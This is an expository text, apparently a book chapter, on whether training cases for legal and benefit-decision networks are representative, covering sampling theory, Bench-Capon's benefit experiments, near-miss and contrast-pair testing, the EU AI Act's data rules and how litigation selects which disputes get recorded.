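A set of training cases is free of selection if nothing made some cases more likely than others to be included. Random sampling achieves this, although an unlucky random sample can still differ greatly from the population. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman avoided this problem by defining a representative *method* of sampling instead of a representative sample. Another statistician, Margaret Hogg, pointed out that only a random sample, not one matched to the population on known features, lets one use the features one has checked to draw conclusions about those one cannot check.

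Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at how researchers used these ideas in 108 papers that introduced datasets at one 2021 conference and 32 at another. Researchers claimed coverage in 61 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second, but they claimed that their data were a miniature of the population in only 14 and 31 per cent. In about 9 per cent of the first group, they called their data representative without giving a reason.

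### A file of 100 claims

It matters whether a training set keeps the population's proportions or contains equal numbers of each kind of case. Suppose employees make 95 per cent of an office's claims and seafarers make 5 per cent. Officials grant an employee's claim if it arrives within 30 days and a seafarer's if it arrives within 60. Claims arrive between day 31 and day 60 from 20 per cent of employees and 40 per cent of seafarers. The records omit occupation, so the learning method has to apply one deadline to everyone. It selects either 30 or 60 days, whichever produces fewer errors on 100 training cases.

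| Training cases | Errors with a 30-day deadline | Errors with a 60-day deadline | Deadline chosen | Error rate, employees | Error rate, seafarers | Average error rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 95 employees, 5 seafarers | 2 | 19 | 30 days | 0% | 40% | 2% |
| Equal: 50 employees, 50 seafarers | 20 | 10 | 60 days | 20% | 0% | 19% |

Training on the proportional file improves average accuracy, while training on the equal file helps the network judge the rare group. Neither file is "representative" in a sense that settles which one the office should use.

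The conflict is this sharp because a single deadline cannot suit both groups. If the records included occupation, the method could learn two deadlines, and its accuracy on each group would depend mainly on how many examples it had from that group. Suppose the error rate on a group with n examples is 1/n. The proportional file then gives error rates of about 1 per cent for employees and 20 per cent for seafarers, while the equal file gives 2 per cent for both. Weighted by how common each group is, the average error is 2 per cent either way. A file with 81 employees and 19 seafarers lowers the average to 1.4 per cent. On this assumption, the average is lowest when each group's share of the file is proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a proportional file isn't always the best choice even for average accuracy.

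### The same conflict in census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the two ideas on census records of about 196,000 people in California. They trained linear models, which add up weighted features, to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine features, including age, education and hours worked. In one set of training samples, each sample was a miniature with the right share of each of 54 combinations of age band, sex and race. For another set, they made people more likely to be selected the further their features were from anyone else's. This brings in unusual people and so improves coverage. Each sample had 31,306 people.

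Training on the miniature gave a mean squared error of 0.792 on Californians outside the training data, almost exactly the same as training on five times as many people. The coverage sample's error was 0.832, about 5 per cent higher. But the coverage sample reduced the disparity between White people and Native Americans, who make up 0.9 per cent of the Californian data. The disparity fell from 0.24 to 0.16 on a scale that compares only predicted incomes, where 0 means that they have the same distribution whatever the group. A second measure, which takes people's actual incomes into account, also fell, from 0.0017 to 0.0010.

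When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample gave the lower error in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4 per cent. Coverage therefore also helped when the target population differed from the sampled one. A linear model cannot learn a separate pattern for a small group unless someone adds features for it. A more flexible network might lose less average accuracy by training on a coverage sample.

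This way of seeking coverage finds members of a rare group only if their recorded features are unusual, so it would not help seafarers whose files look just like everyone else's.

### Representative for a set of rules

Learning theory has an exact notion of a representative sample, which it defines by the rules that the learning method can choose from. A training set is ε-representative for a set of rules H if

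|training error of h − true error of h| ≤ ε for every rule h in H.

This is useful because it limits the harm done by trusting the training error. Let ĥ be the rule in H with the lowest training error and h* the rule with the lowest true error. Then

true error of ĥ ≤ training error of ĥ + ε ≤ training error of h* + ε ≤ true error of h* + 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the definition, and the middle one holds because no rule has a lower training error than ĥ. The method therefore does at most 2ε worse than the best rule available to it. A random sample of 2,935 claims, the number calculated earlier for conjunctions, is 0.05-representative with 95 per cent probability.

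The same cases can be representative for one set of rules and not for another. A random sample of 280 claims is probably 0.16-representative for the conjunctions. If the 1,024 possible claims are equally common, that sample leaves about 76 per cent of them unseen. If the method may choose any rule, one of the permitted rules matches every case in the sample and misjudges every unseen claim. That rule has a training error of zero and a true error of about 76 per cent, so the sample is far from representative for this larger set of rules.

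The proportional file of 100 claims meets the definition for the two deadlines, because its error counts of 2 and 19 exactly match the true error rates of 2 and 19 per cent. The equal file fails because its training error is 20 per cent for a deadline whose true error is 2 per cent. But like the earlier guarantees, the definition concerns average error, so a file can meet it without including any cases of a kind that makes up less than ε of the population.

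### Representative training in survey sampling

Survey statisticians have a different definition, which follows Neyman in concentrating on how people draw the cases. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, start with a fixed population, such as all the claims that an office received last year. The office samples some claims using known probabilities, finds out the right label for each, trains on part of the sample and keeps the rest for testing. Training is representative if, for every claim i in the population,

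E[prediction for i | i is in the test set] = E[prediction for i | i is outside the sample],

where E is the average over all the samples and training sets that the procedure could have produced.

The smallest example has four claims. The office samples two at random, then randomly picks one of them to train on and tests on the other. The training case is equally likely to be claim 2, 3 or 4 whether claim 1 is the test case or outside the sample. The average prediction for claim 1 is therefore the same in both situations, whatever learning method the office uses, so errors on the test cases are a fair guide to errors on claims the office never sampled. This holds whenever both stages use simple random sampling.

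Random sampling doesn't make the predictions good. Another example from Zhang and colleagues, adapted here to claims, shows why. Suppose an office has 101 claims. Only two have an unusual feature, and one of those two is the only claim that should succeed. The office samples 50 claims at random and gives each remaining claim the label of its nearest sampled neighbour. On average, the predicted success rate among the remaining claims will be only about half the true rate. Zhang and colleagues show how to correct such a total using the test errors. They leave open whether individual predictions, which are what matter to a claimant, can be corrected in a similar way.

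### How likely is a missing kind?

To judge every kind of case well, a network needs training cases that cover every kind, with enough examples of each, features that record what matters, and labels from the right people. A proper sample alone does not guarantee these.

Random sampling doesn't guarantee coverage. If a kind of case has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the probability that it is missing from 2,400 random cases is

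(1 − 0.001)^2400 ≈ e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. Getting this below 1 per cent takes about 4,600 cases. An office with one such kind might accept the risk, but if there are 50 of them, about four or five will be missing from a file of 2,400, and the chance that the file contains them all is only about 1 per cent.

One example is often too few. An office needs about 15,700 random cases to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least ten examples of a 1-in-1,000 kind. Testing requires even more cases. In the earlier calculation, showing that the error rate on a particular kind was below 5 per cent took 60 test cases of that kind with no mistakes. Finding 60 cases of a 1-in-1,000 kind would take about 60,000 random cases. Looking for rare kinds deliberately takes far less work, but the office then has to reweight the cases if it also needs correct averages.

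These calculations need the frequency of the rare kind, which an office seldom knows. The Good–Turing estimate gets round this by using kinds that the office has seen exactly once. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ kinds occur exactly once among m cases, then

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / m.

Suppose officials sort 2,400 past claims into kinds and find 120 kinds with a single claim each. They can divide 120 by 2,400 to estimate that about one new claim in 20 will be of a kind that the file lacks. They don't need to know how many unseen kinds there are.

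The estimate works because a rare kind adds almost the same amount to N₁/m as to the chance that the next case is of a missing kind. If a kind has frequency p, the chance that it is missing from m cases and then turns up next is p(1 − p)^m. Its expected contribution to N₁/m is the chance that it occurs exactly once, divided by m, or p(1 − p)^(m−1). Summing over all kinds gives the estimate. In the earlier example with 200 rare types and 1,000 training cases, about 74 types appeared once, so the estimate is 7.4 per cent. This agrees with the share of future claims that belonged to missing types.

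The estimate depends on how finely officials sort the claims. It is 100 per cent if they treat every difference in wording as a new kind, because every claim is then the only one of its kind, and probably zero if they use three broad headings. The useful kinds are the ones that need different treatment, and officials may not know all of them. The formula also relies on the earlier assumption of independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't account for a kind of claim that first appears next year.

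### Features and deciders

More cases cannot make up for a missing feature. In the example with deadlines, an office that trained its network on 100,000 proportionally sampled claims without recording occupation would still misjudge 40 per cent of seafarers' claims. It also couldn't check whether its file covered seafarers, because nothing in the file would identify them.

The people whose decisions supply the labels are also a sample, and whether they are representative is a separate question. Chasalow and Levy describe an old case of this problem. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in each American town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The reporters were useful because they were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began reporting only on their own farms,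 so it began to matter whether those who replied were like the rest.

Whether the people who decide the training cases should be experts or a cross-section of the public also depends on why their labels count. A court's rulings count because of its authority, so judges need not be typical citizens. But Blass and Forbus used majority verdicts, so it matters who took part in the study. Guarini's burden cases show that even a perfect sample of situations cannot make up for a one-sided group of people deciding them.

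### When the target population is unknown

A file of training cases is representative only in relation to a particular population of cases, so no calculation on the file alone can show whether it is representative. Two offices might have identical files of 2,400 claims, none of them from seafarers. If the first office will never receive a seafarer's claim and the second is about to open a branch in a port, the file covers every kind of claim the first office needs but lacks one that the second needs.

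Random sampling normally gives a reason to trust that a sample is representative, even on features that nobody has checked. But it requires every member of the population to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and future claims cannot be selected. Past claims can be treated as a random sample of future ones only if the process that produces claims stays the same. Archives can be unrepresentative even of past disputes, since many never reach a recorded decision.

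Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem of time with a dispute over American life insurance. In the 1880s, insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from sources that included the 1870 census. Activists replied that the Civil War had made the future so different from the past that figures from the earlier period, however accurate, could not represent the later one. More representative data could have answered this argument, but not their other one, that equal treatment was a matter of right whatever the figures showed.

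When an archive is split at random into training and test cases, the test cases represent the archive, so a good test score shows that the network would do well on more cases from the archive. The split doesn't help when the target population is unknown. Chasalow and Levy warn that the word "generalisation" can make such a result sound like more than it is.

Representativeness is easier to disprove than to prove. One seafarer's claim is enough to show that a file lacked coverage, but familiar claims, however many arrive, can't show that the file includes every kind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that representativeness is practically impossible to guarantee when the target distribution is poorly understood or there are many features. They recommend that developers name the target population, document how they sampled it, test on several datasets and keep monitoring the system in use.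 Where the risks are high, they suggest first running the system in shadow mode, in which it produces judgments that nobody acts on. This tests the system on real cases from the target population, at least as that population is during the trial.

### "Sufficiently representative" data in EU law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk systems, including some that judge cases, to use representative data. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* explains that high-risk uses include the administration of justice, although a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, which could include a benefits office's network.

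According to Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as far as possible complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. Validation data are cases that developers use to compare versions of a system. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also reflect the system's particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Providers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

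The wording leaves open whether the training cases must be a miniature of the target population or cover its variety. The requirement for appropriate statistical properties could mean either, while the duty to identify gaps is closer to coverage. The text sets no minimum number of cases and no permitted error. But it ties every requirement to the intended purpose, so a provider must define the target population before it can claim to comply.

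An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these obligations in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Checking whether particular groups are missing from the data or badly served by the system can require sensitive information such as ethnicity. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment lets providers and deployers of AI systems in general process such information to detect and correct bias, if it is strictly necessary.

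The standard that should explain how to meet Article 10, prEN 18284, is still a draft. Its scope includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. In October 2025, the European standards bodies decided to speed up their work on the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will skip the formal vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well. But the first standard to gain legal recognition under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management under Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal with which systems count as high-risk.

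Providers can already use more general measures of data quality. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026) describes a technical report from ETSI, another European standards body, that gives formulas for 18 such measures. ETSI's researchers tried the measures on a well-known set of US census records, in which about 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women were high earners. The report treats that gap as a warning sign of bias, which it may be, but a perfectly representative sample of a population with equally unequal earnings would show the same gap.

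## Can a network score well on new cases and still have learned the wrong rule?

A network can learn the wrong rule and still judge almost every new case correctly if the cases that would expose its mistake are rare. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon showed this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993). He used a welfare benefit that he had invented, so that he would know exactly what the network should learn.

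### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claim succeeds only if it meets all six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
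5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient.

These conditions depend on twelve features of a claim. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones, because a developer who doesn't know the rule would find it easiest to include every available feature. A program then generated 2,400 training cases. Half met every condition. The other half were six groups of 200, one for each condition. Each claim failed its group's condition and had random values for its other features. Since random values tend to fail other conditions too, a typical refused claim failed about four of the six. Sets built this way are now called type A.

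Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers. On 2,000 new type A cases they scored 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent.

He then tested the age condition separately, using made-up claims that met the other five conditions and varying the claimant's age from 0 to 100 for both men and women. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted the claim at almost any age, even to small children. The third network's decisions varied with age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest test score of the three. In a similar test of the distance condition, all three networks behaved as if every claim met it.

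### Why training missed two of the conditions

Bench-Capon explained the high scores by counting the mistakes an incomplete rule would produce. Suppose a network has learned four of the six conditions and ignores the other two. It correctly refuses the 800 claims built to fail the four it has learned. That leaves 400 claims built to fail one of the other two. If random values fail each condition half the time, 200 of these claims will also fail the first learned condition by chance, 100 of the rest will fail the second, 50 the third and 25 the fourth. The network refuses all of these too, so it makes only 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99 per cent.

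Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. The feature ranges they give make it possible to replace the assumption of one half with exact odds. Random contributions fail the second condition 81 per cent of the time, for example, and random amounts of capital fail the fifth 70 per cent of the time. The expected number of claims that fail on distance and on nothing else is

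200 × 0.38 × 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 1,

where 200 is the number of claims built to fail on distance and the other numbers are the chances of meeting each remaining condition.

Learning the distance condition would therefore correct only about one error in 2,400 training cases, so the network can score almost as well in training without it. The condition is also hard to learn indirectly. Every claimant who isn't married to the patient loses, so marriage correlates with success across the whole training set. Distance alone does not, because a hospital 20 miles away satisfies the condition for an in-patient but fails it for an out-patient.

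Bench-Capon's second training set, type B, had 1,200 valid claims and 1,200 near misses, cases that fail exactly one condition. Each condition was failed by 200 of the near misses. The table gives the replication's average accuracy over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer. The near-miss counts are calculated from how Steging and colleagues built their data.

| Training cases | Near misses on age | Near misses on distance | Type A test | Type B test | Age test | Distance test |
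|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | about 1 | about 1 | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 type A | about 29 | about 22 | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 type B | 200 | 200 | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 type B | about 4,170 | about 4,170 | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The single-condition scores rise with the number of near misses, not with the size of the training set. Networks learned much more about age and distance from 2,400 type B cases than from 50,000 type A cases. Even the 60.22 per cent on the age test is only slightly better than the 57.5 per cent that refusing every claim would score.

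The type B test also shows that the first network had other faults besides missing two conditions. If it had applied the other four perfectly, it would have scored 83 per cent on that test, not 72. Only about nine of the 1,200 refused claims in its training set failed exactly one condition, so the set contained little evidence that a single failure is enough for a refusal. The network could do well by learning a different rule, which was to refuse only claims that failed several conditions.

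These networks were probably large enough to represent the age and distance conditions. Steging and colleagues also tested a simpler benefit with only those two conditions and no irrelevant features. After training on 50,000 type A cases, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.68 per cent on the age test and 97.75 per cent on the distance test. A network that ignored distance in this version would misjudge nearly 10 per cent of the training cases, so training strongly favoured learning the condition. Removing the irrelevant features may also have helped.

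Networks trained on near misses didn't always learn the exact rule. After training on type B cases, one of Bench-Capon's networks had the right five-year gap between men and women but put the pension ages at 45 and 50. It also switched its answer at 40 miles instead of 50. His network with three hidden layers never scored much above 80 per cent. In the replication, the switch came at 50 miles, and training on 50,000 type B cases also produced the right pension ages.

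### Representative cases can hide the rule

The type A network's true error is about 1 per cent, but this is an average, and a condition that decides roughly one claim in 2,400 barely affects it. A training set can therefore be representative of future claims and still contain almost no evidence about part of the rule.

This does little harm while the mix of claims stays the same. But suppose the office puts a questionnaire on its website, and people who fail three or four conditions stop applying. Most of the claims that should fail are now near misses. This is a covariate shift, because the mix of claims has changed but the right answer to each claim hasn't. If the new mix resembles type B, the network's accuracy drops from 99 per cent to about 72. Assuming it still grants the valid claims, it now pays more than half of the people it should refuse.

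The office could not have detected the problem from its test scores, and might even have rejected a better network because of them. The networks trained on 2,400 type B cases had learned the conditions far better than those trained on type A cases, but scored almost three percentage points lower on the type A test. With 50,000 cases the difference was only 0.16 points, but the networks with the worse rule still scored higher. Training on near misses therefore helps guard against learning the wrong rule, but it lowers accuracy on the present mix of cases, especially when data are scarce.

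Real records may make a better training set than type A. Bench-Capon pointed out that people seldom claim a benefit they have no chance of getting, so refused claims may fail only one or two conditions, and only narrowly. He was wary of relying on this because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions. An office that doesn't know the rule cannot tell which type of training set it has.

He also thought the rule behind the network's answers mattered even when the answers were right. A correct answer is enough in speech recognition, but a legal decision has to be justified, and a rule that treats every claimant as old enough does not justify paying a benefit to someone who happens to be 70.

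### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues found a similar problem when they used real law, the part of the Dutch civil code that determines when someone who commits a wrongful act must repair the damage. It has five conditions, some with exceptions. For instance, breaking a statutory duty is unlawful unless there is a justification. Another condition is imputability, meaning the act can be attributed to the person who did it. Any one of three grounds is enough to establish it.

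Each case has ten yes/no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which included nearly every possible case, made almost no mistakes. Networks with one hidden layer trained on only 500 cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the possibilities, still scored 98.45 per cent on the ordinary test and 91.22 per cent on a test of imputability alone.

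The second score is worse than it sounds, because the act is imputable in 87.5 per cent of the cases in that test, and a network that did not use this condition at all would score 87.5 per cent. Nearly all the mistakes were in the cases where the act was not imputable. Steging and colleagues report that networks with three hidden layers misjudged 87.5 per cent of those cases, although the accuracy figures in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* imply a share closer to 70 per cent. By either figure, the networks made little use of imputability.

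Near misses were scarce here too. The duty is absent in 912 of the possible cases, but only 16 of those fail on imputability alone. The smaller training set had 250 of the 912, so on average it would contain about four of these near misses, compared with about 15 that failed only on unlawfulness, a condition the networks learned better.

### When nobody has written the rule down

All these tests require knowing the rule, and records of real decisions don't include it. Bench-Capon chose an artificial problem because, in a poorly understood area of law, nobody could have checked what his networks had learned. This is a serious objection to using such tests in practice, since people often want a network because there is no written rule.

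Examining the network itself only partly shows which rule it has learned. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as the input and the features as the output, to see which features went with success. Marriage and absence stood out, but two irrelevant features ranked above the claimant's sex. Distance and type of patient hardly showed up, because a successful claim can have any value of either one. Current methods for measuring how much each feature contributes to a decision have similar limits. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, applied two of them, SHAP and LIME, to networks of this kind and found that a network could be accurate and respond to the relevant features without having a sound basis for its decisions.

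An official can test one condition without knowing the whole rule. If she knows only that claimants must be married to the patient, she can take some successful claims, change that one fact and check that the network refuses them. Steging and colleagues propose a general method of this kind, in which experts first check ordinary accuracy, then design test cases for particular conditions and compare the network's answers with the ones they expect.

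In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) applied the method to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had already modelled the article as 32 yes/no factors that determine five issues, with a violation only if all five issues are answered in the applicant's favour. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial cases from this model and scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

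The networks scored 99.49 on ordinary cases, but only 93.09 and 94.94 on tests of the two most complex issues. Training on near misses raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08. Accuracy on ordinary cases also rose, to 99.90. The benefit was greatest when the training set was small, as legal datasets often are. To imitate inconsistent records, the researchers reversed some of the factors at random without changing the verdicts. Near-miss training still gave the better score on ordinary cases as long as they reversed fewer than about 30 per cent of the factors.

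These cases were still artificial. To use the method on real judgments, experts would have to read each one and record its 32 factors. The experts' model of the article may also differ from what the court does, so a failed test could be their mistake rather than the network's. Even so, ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for such tests. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) complain in their survey of the field, *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, that researchers pay too much attention to convenient but uninformative benchmark scores.

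### Changing one fact in a real case

Contrast pairs can test for near misses with real case files. To make a pair, someone edits a decided case just enough to reverse the right answer. *TypedCSIP* (2026) traces the technique to Kaushik and colleagues, who had people edit documents this way and then trained models on both versions. *TypedCSIP* itself uses small expert revisions to train a system that detects conflicts in Chinese legislation.

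Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, made 11,478 contrast pairs from Chinese criminal cases, covering 261 charges. Each pair contains a version of a case in which the facts establish the charge and a version in which a decisive condition has changed so that they no longer do. The change concerns the elements of the offence, the unlawfulness of the act or the defendant's culpability. Kepu Zhang and colleagues had used this three-stage analysis in a 2025 study of non-guilty verdicts. A language model helped write the altered cases, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample.

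The researchers found that two language models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, often kept the guilty verdict after the decisive fact had changed. After further training on 9,181 of the pairs, both models scored about 99 per cent on pairs they had not seen. But Wang and colleagues also tested the retrained models on cases from two other collections, removing evidence instead of altering a fact. When the remaining evidence was insufficient, the models still found the charge established in 94 to 97 per cent of cases.

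So near-miss training can itself produce a high score without teaching the intended rule. The models may have learned to recognise the kind of change the researchers made to the pairs rather than judge whether the facts support the charge, and Wang and colleagues consider such a shortcut a possible explanation. Their own method, which edits selected weights directly, scored lower on the pairs, at 91 and 87 per cent, but reduced the unsupported guilty verdicts in the second test to just under half.

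*LexFlip* (2026) tests whether automatic measures notice changes in legal meaning, such as replacing the French word for "must" with the word for "may". It has a similar weakness, because its edits follow templates and a developer could tune a system to pass without making it any better at law in general. *LexFlip* is therefore meant as a minimum requirement, and passing it proves much less than failing it does. The paper also says that such tests need a control in which the text is reworded without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the answers as often as a legal change does, the answers are unstable and don't show sensitivity to legal meaning.

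In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdicts depend on the law it names. They kept the facts of each case the same and changed the legal question, for instance from the right to private life to the ban on torture. The verdict changed in 31 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the model. As a control, they reworded the original question, which changed the verdict in 14 to 23 per cent of cases, so part of the apparent sensitivity to the law was sensitivity to wording.

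An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, because the same facts can violate both rights or neither. Each comparison also used only 30 cases per model. The results therefore support distrusting a model's citations more than they support any particular estimate of how often it ignores the law. Across four sets of tasks, the models named the correct authority in at least two-thirds of their answers, even where changing the authority seldom changed the verdict.

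### Cues that have nothing to do with the law

A network may also rely on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the outcome in the records but should have no bearing on it. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) gives examples from that court. Applicants bring certain complaints more often against a few governments, so the name of the state helps predict the result. The length of the statement of facts helps too, because the court needs fewer facts to dismiss an inadmissible application. The statement is also part of the judgment, so its wording and layout can reflect the decision the network is supposed to predict.

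A larger random sample of the same judgments wouldn't solve this problem or reveal it in testing, because the cues would be just as common in it. The researchers trained simple models to find the words and other attributes that predicted outcomes, and asked experts to mark the ones that should not matter. They then used adversarial training, which penalises a network when the unwanted information can be recovered from its internal values.

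A network doesn't necessarily use every cue in the records. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding the cues it does use. The method searches for simple yes/no properties of a text that are associated with a particular label, and checks that the association holds in data kept out of the search. It then tests whether each property affects the network's answers, and discards those that don't.

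Someone still has to decide which cues are improper, because the statistics can't show which ones are. A state's name should not determine the outcome of a case. But a state with unusually bad prisons may lose more prison cases because it commits more violations, so a network that cannot use the name may score slightly lower on the court's present mix of cases. As with near-miss training, learning a better rule may lower the test score.

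## Why are recorded past cases seldom a fair sample of future ones?

Recorded cases are seldom a fair sample because, at each step before a dispute is recorded, people decide whether it goes further. A worker who loses her job unfairly may never complain. If she does, her employer may pay her to drop the claim. If the claim reaches a tribunal, the tribunal may not publish its ruling.

### From a dispute to a training file

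Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Trouble with Cases*, note that in American litigation only some events lead to disputes, some disputes to lawsuits, some lawsuits to verdicts, some verdicts to appeals and some appeals to published opinions. At every step, ordinary cases are the most likely to drop out, largely because litigation is expensive. Their example is the well-known verdict against McDonald's over a customer's coffee burns. Few people heard of the similar suits that courts dismissed or that companies settled for small sums. Fewer still heard of the burns that led to no suit, or thought about the billions of hot drinks that hurt nobody.

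Each step between a dispute and a digital record removes different cases. People who know their rights and can afford a lawyer are more likely to complain. Settlements are often confidential, so they leave no label. Higher courts may choose which cases to hear. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, reports that the US Supreme Court gave full opinions in 83 of the 7,781 cases presented to it in its October 2003 term, about 1 per cent. Digital records also miss cases because some old rulings exist only on paper and courts often seal cases about children.

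Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose two kinds of dispute are equally common, and each dispute must pass five steps to reach the file. If half the disputes of the first kind pass each step, about 3.1 per cent reach the file. If 30 per cent of the second kind pass each step, only 0.24 per cent do. The file then has almost 13 cases of the first kind for every case of the second.

An administrative archive can avoid most of these steps. A benefits office has a decision on every claim it received, so its records lack only the people who never claimed and the files it didn't keep. A developer who trains on published appeals against those decisions gets a much more heavily selected set of cases.

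### Which disputes go to trial?

George Priest and Benjamin Klein published the best-known model of settlement in 1984. Suppose a plaintiff claims £100,000 and a trial would cost each side £15,000. If both sides think she has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a trial is worth £75,000 to her on average and would cost the defendant £105,000. Any settlement between those sums leaves both better off. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic about her chances than the defendant is:

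P_p − P_d > C / J,

where P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, P_d is the defendant's estimate of that same chance, C is the combined extra cost of a trial and J is the sum at stake. Here C/J is 0.3, so their estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points.

Differences that large are rare in clear cases. Suppose the plaintiff wins if the strength of her claim is above zero, and each side estimates that strength with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the plaintiff's estimate is half a unit too high and the defendant's is half a unit too low. If the true strength is zero, they put her chances at 69 and 31 per cent and go to trial. If it is 3, both put her chances above 99 per cent and they settle.

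The disputes that reach trial are therefore mostly close to the line, with about as many just above it as just below. This gives the model's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs win about half of all trials. The prediction becomes more exact as the two sides' errors shrink, and it doesn't depend on how many plaintiffs across all disputes deserve to win. If the courts move the line in the plaintiffs' favour, settlements become more generous, and the disputes that reach trial are then mostly those close to the new line.

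The prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. An insurer may fear that losing one case will encourage many others, so it settles the cases it expects to lose and goes to trial with those it expects to win. Plaintiffs then win fewer than half of the trials.

Researchers have found more support for the selection effect than for the figure of 50 per cent. Schauer distinguishes a strong version of the theory, in which only fifty-fifty cases go to trial, from a weaker one, in which clear cases are less likely to go to trial. He cites an experiment by Robert Thomas in which the choice to litigate depended on how far apart the two sides' estimates were and how close the dispute was to the legal line. He also cites Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller, who tried to explain why win rates deviate from 50 per cent, and Keith Hylton, who attributed patterns in win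 rates to one side's having better information. Even if only the weaker version is true, trial records are a poor guide to disputes in general, as this made-up example shows.

| Kind of dispute | Disputes | Share tried | Trials | Trials the plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff clearly right | 700 | 2% | 14 | 14 |
| Defendant clearly right | 200 | 2% | 4 | 0 |
| Close | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
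| All | 1,000 | 6.8% | 68 | 39 |

Close disputes make up 10 per cent of all disputes but 74 per cent of trials. If plaintiffs are right in half of the close disputes, they are right in 75 per cent of all disputes but win only 57 per cent of trials.

A file of trials can be a useful training set. Close cases help a network learn the boundary between outcomes, much as near misses did in Bench-Capon's experiment, but their labels are less reliable because another judge might have decided many of them differently. The file would suit a network that will judge disputes at trial, but would be much less suitable for a website that advises anyone with a grievance, because most of the website's users will have clear cases, which are rare in the file.

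### Does the case before a court seem too typical?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks selection is only part of the problem. Defenders of the common law, in which judges make rules while deciding disputes, say that a real case shows a judge how a rule will work. Schauer replies that it can also mislead her about the other cases the rule will govern.

The argument relies on research into how people misjudge frequencies. People overestimate the frequency of things that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic), so someone who has just heard of a death from a rattlesnake bite will overestimate how common such deaths are. They also stay too close to the first example they consider (anchoring) and give too much weight to the features an example emphasises (issue framing). A judge must decide one case that she sees in great detail, which narrows her attention further. She may therefore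 choose a rule that gives the right result for these parties but the wrong one for most later parties.

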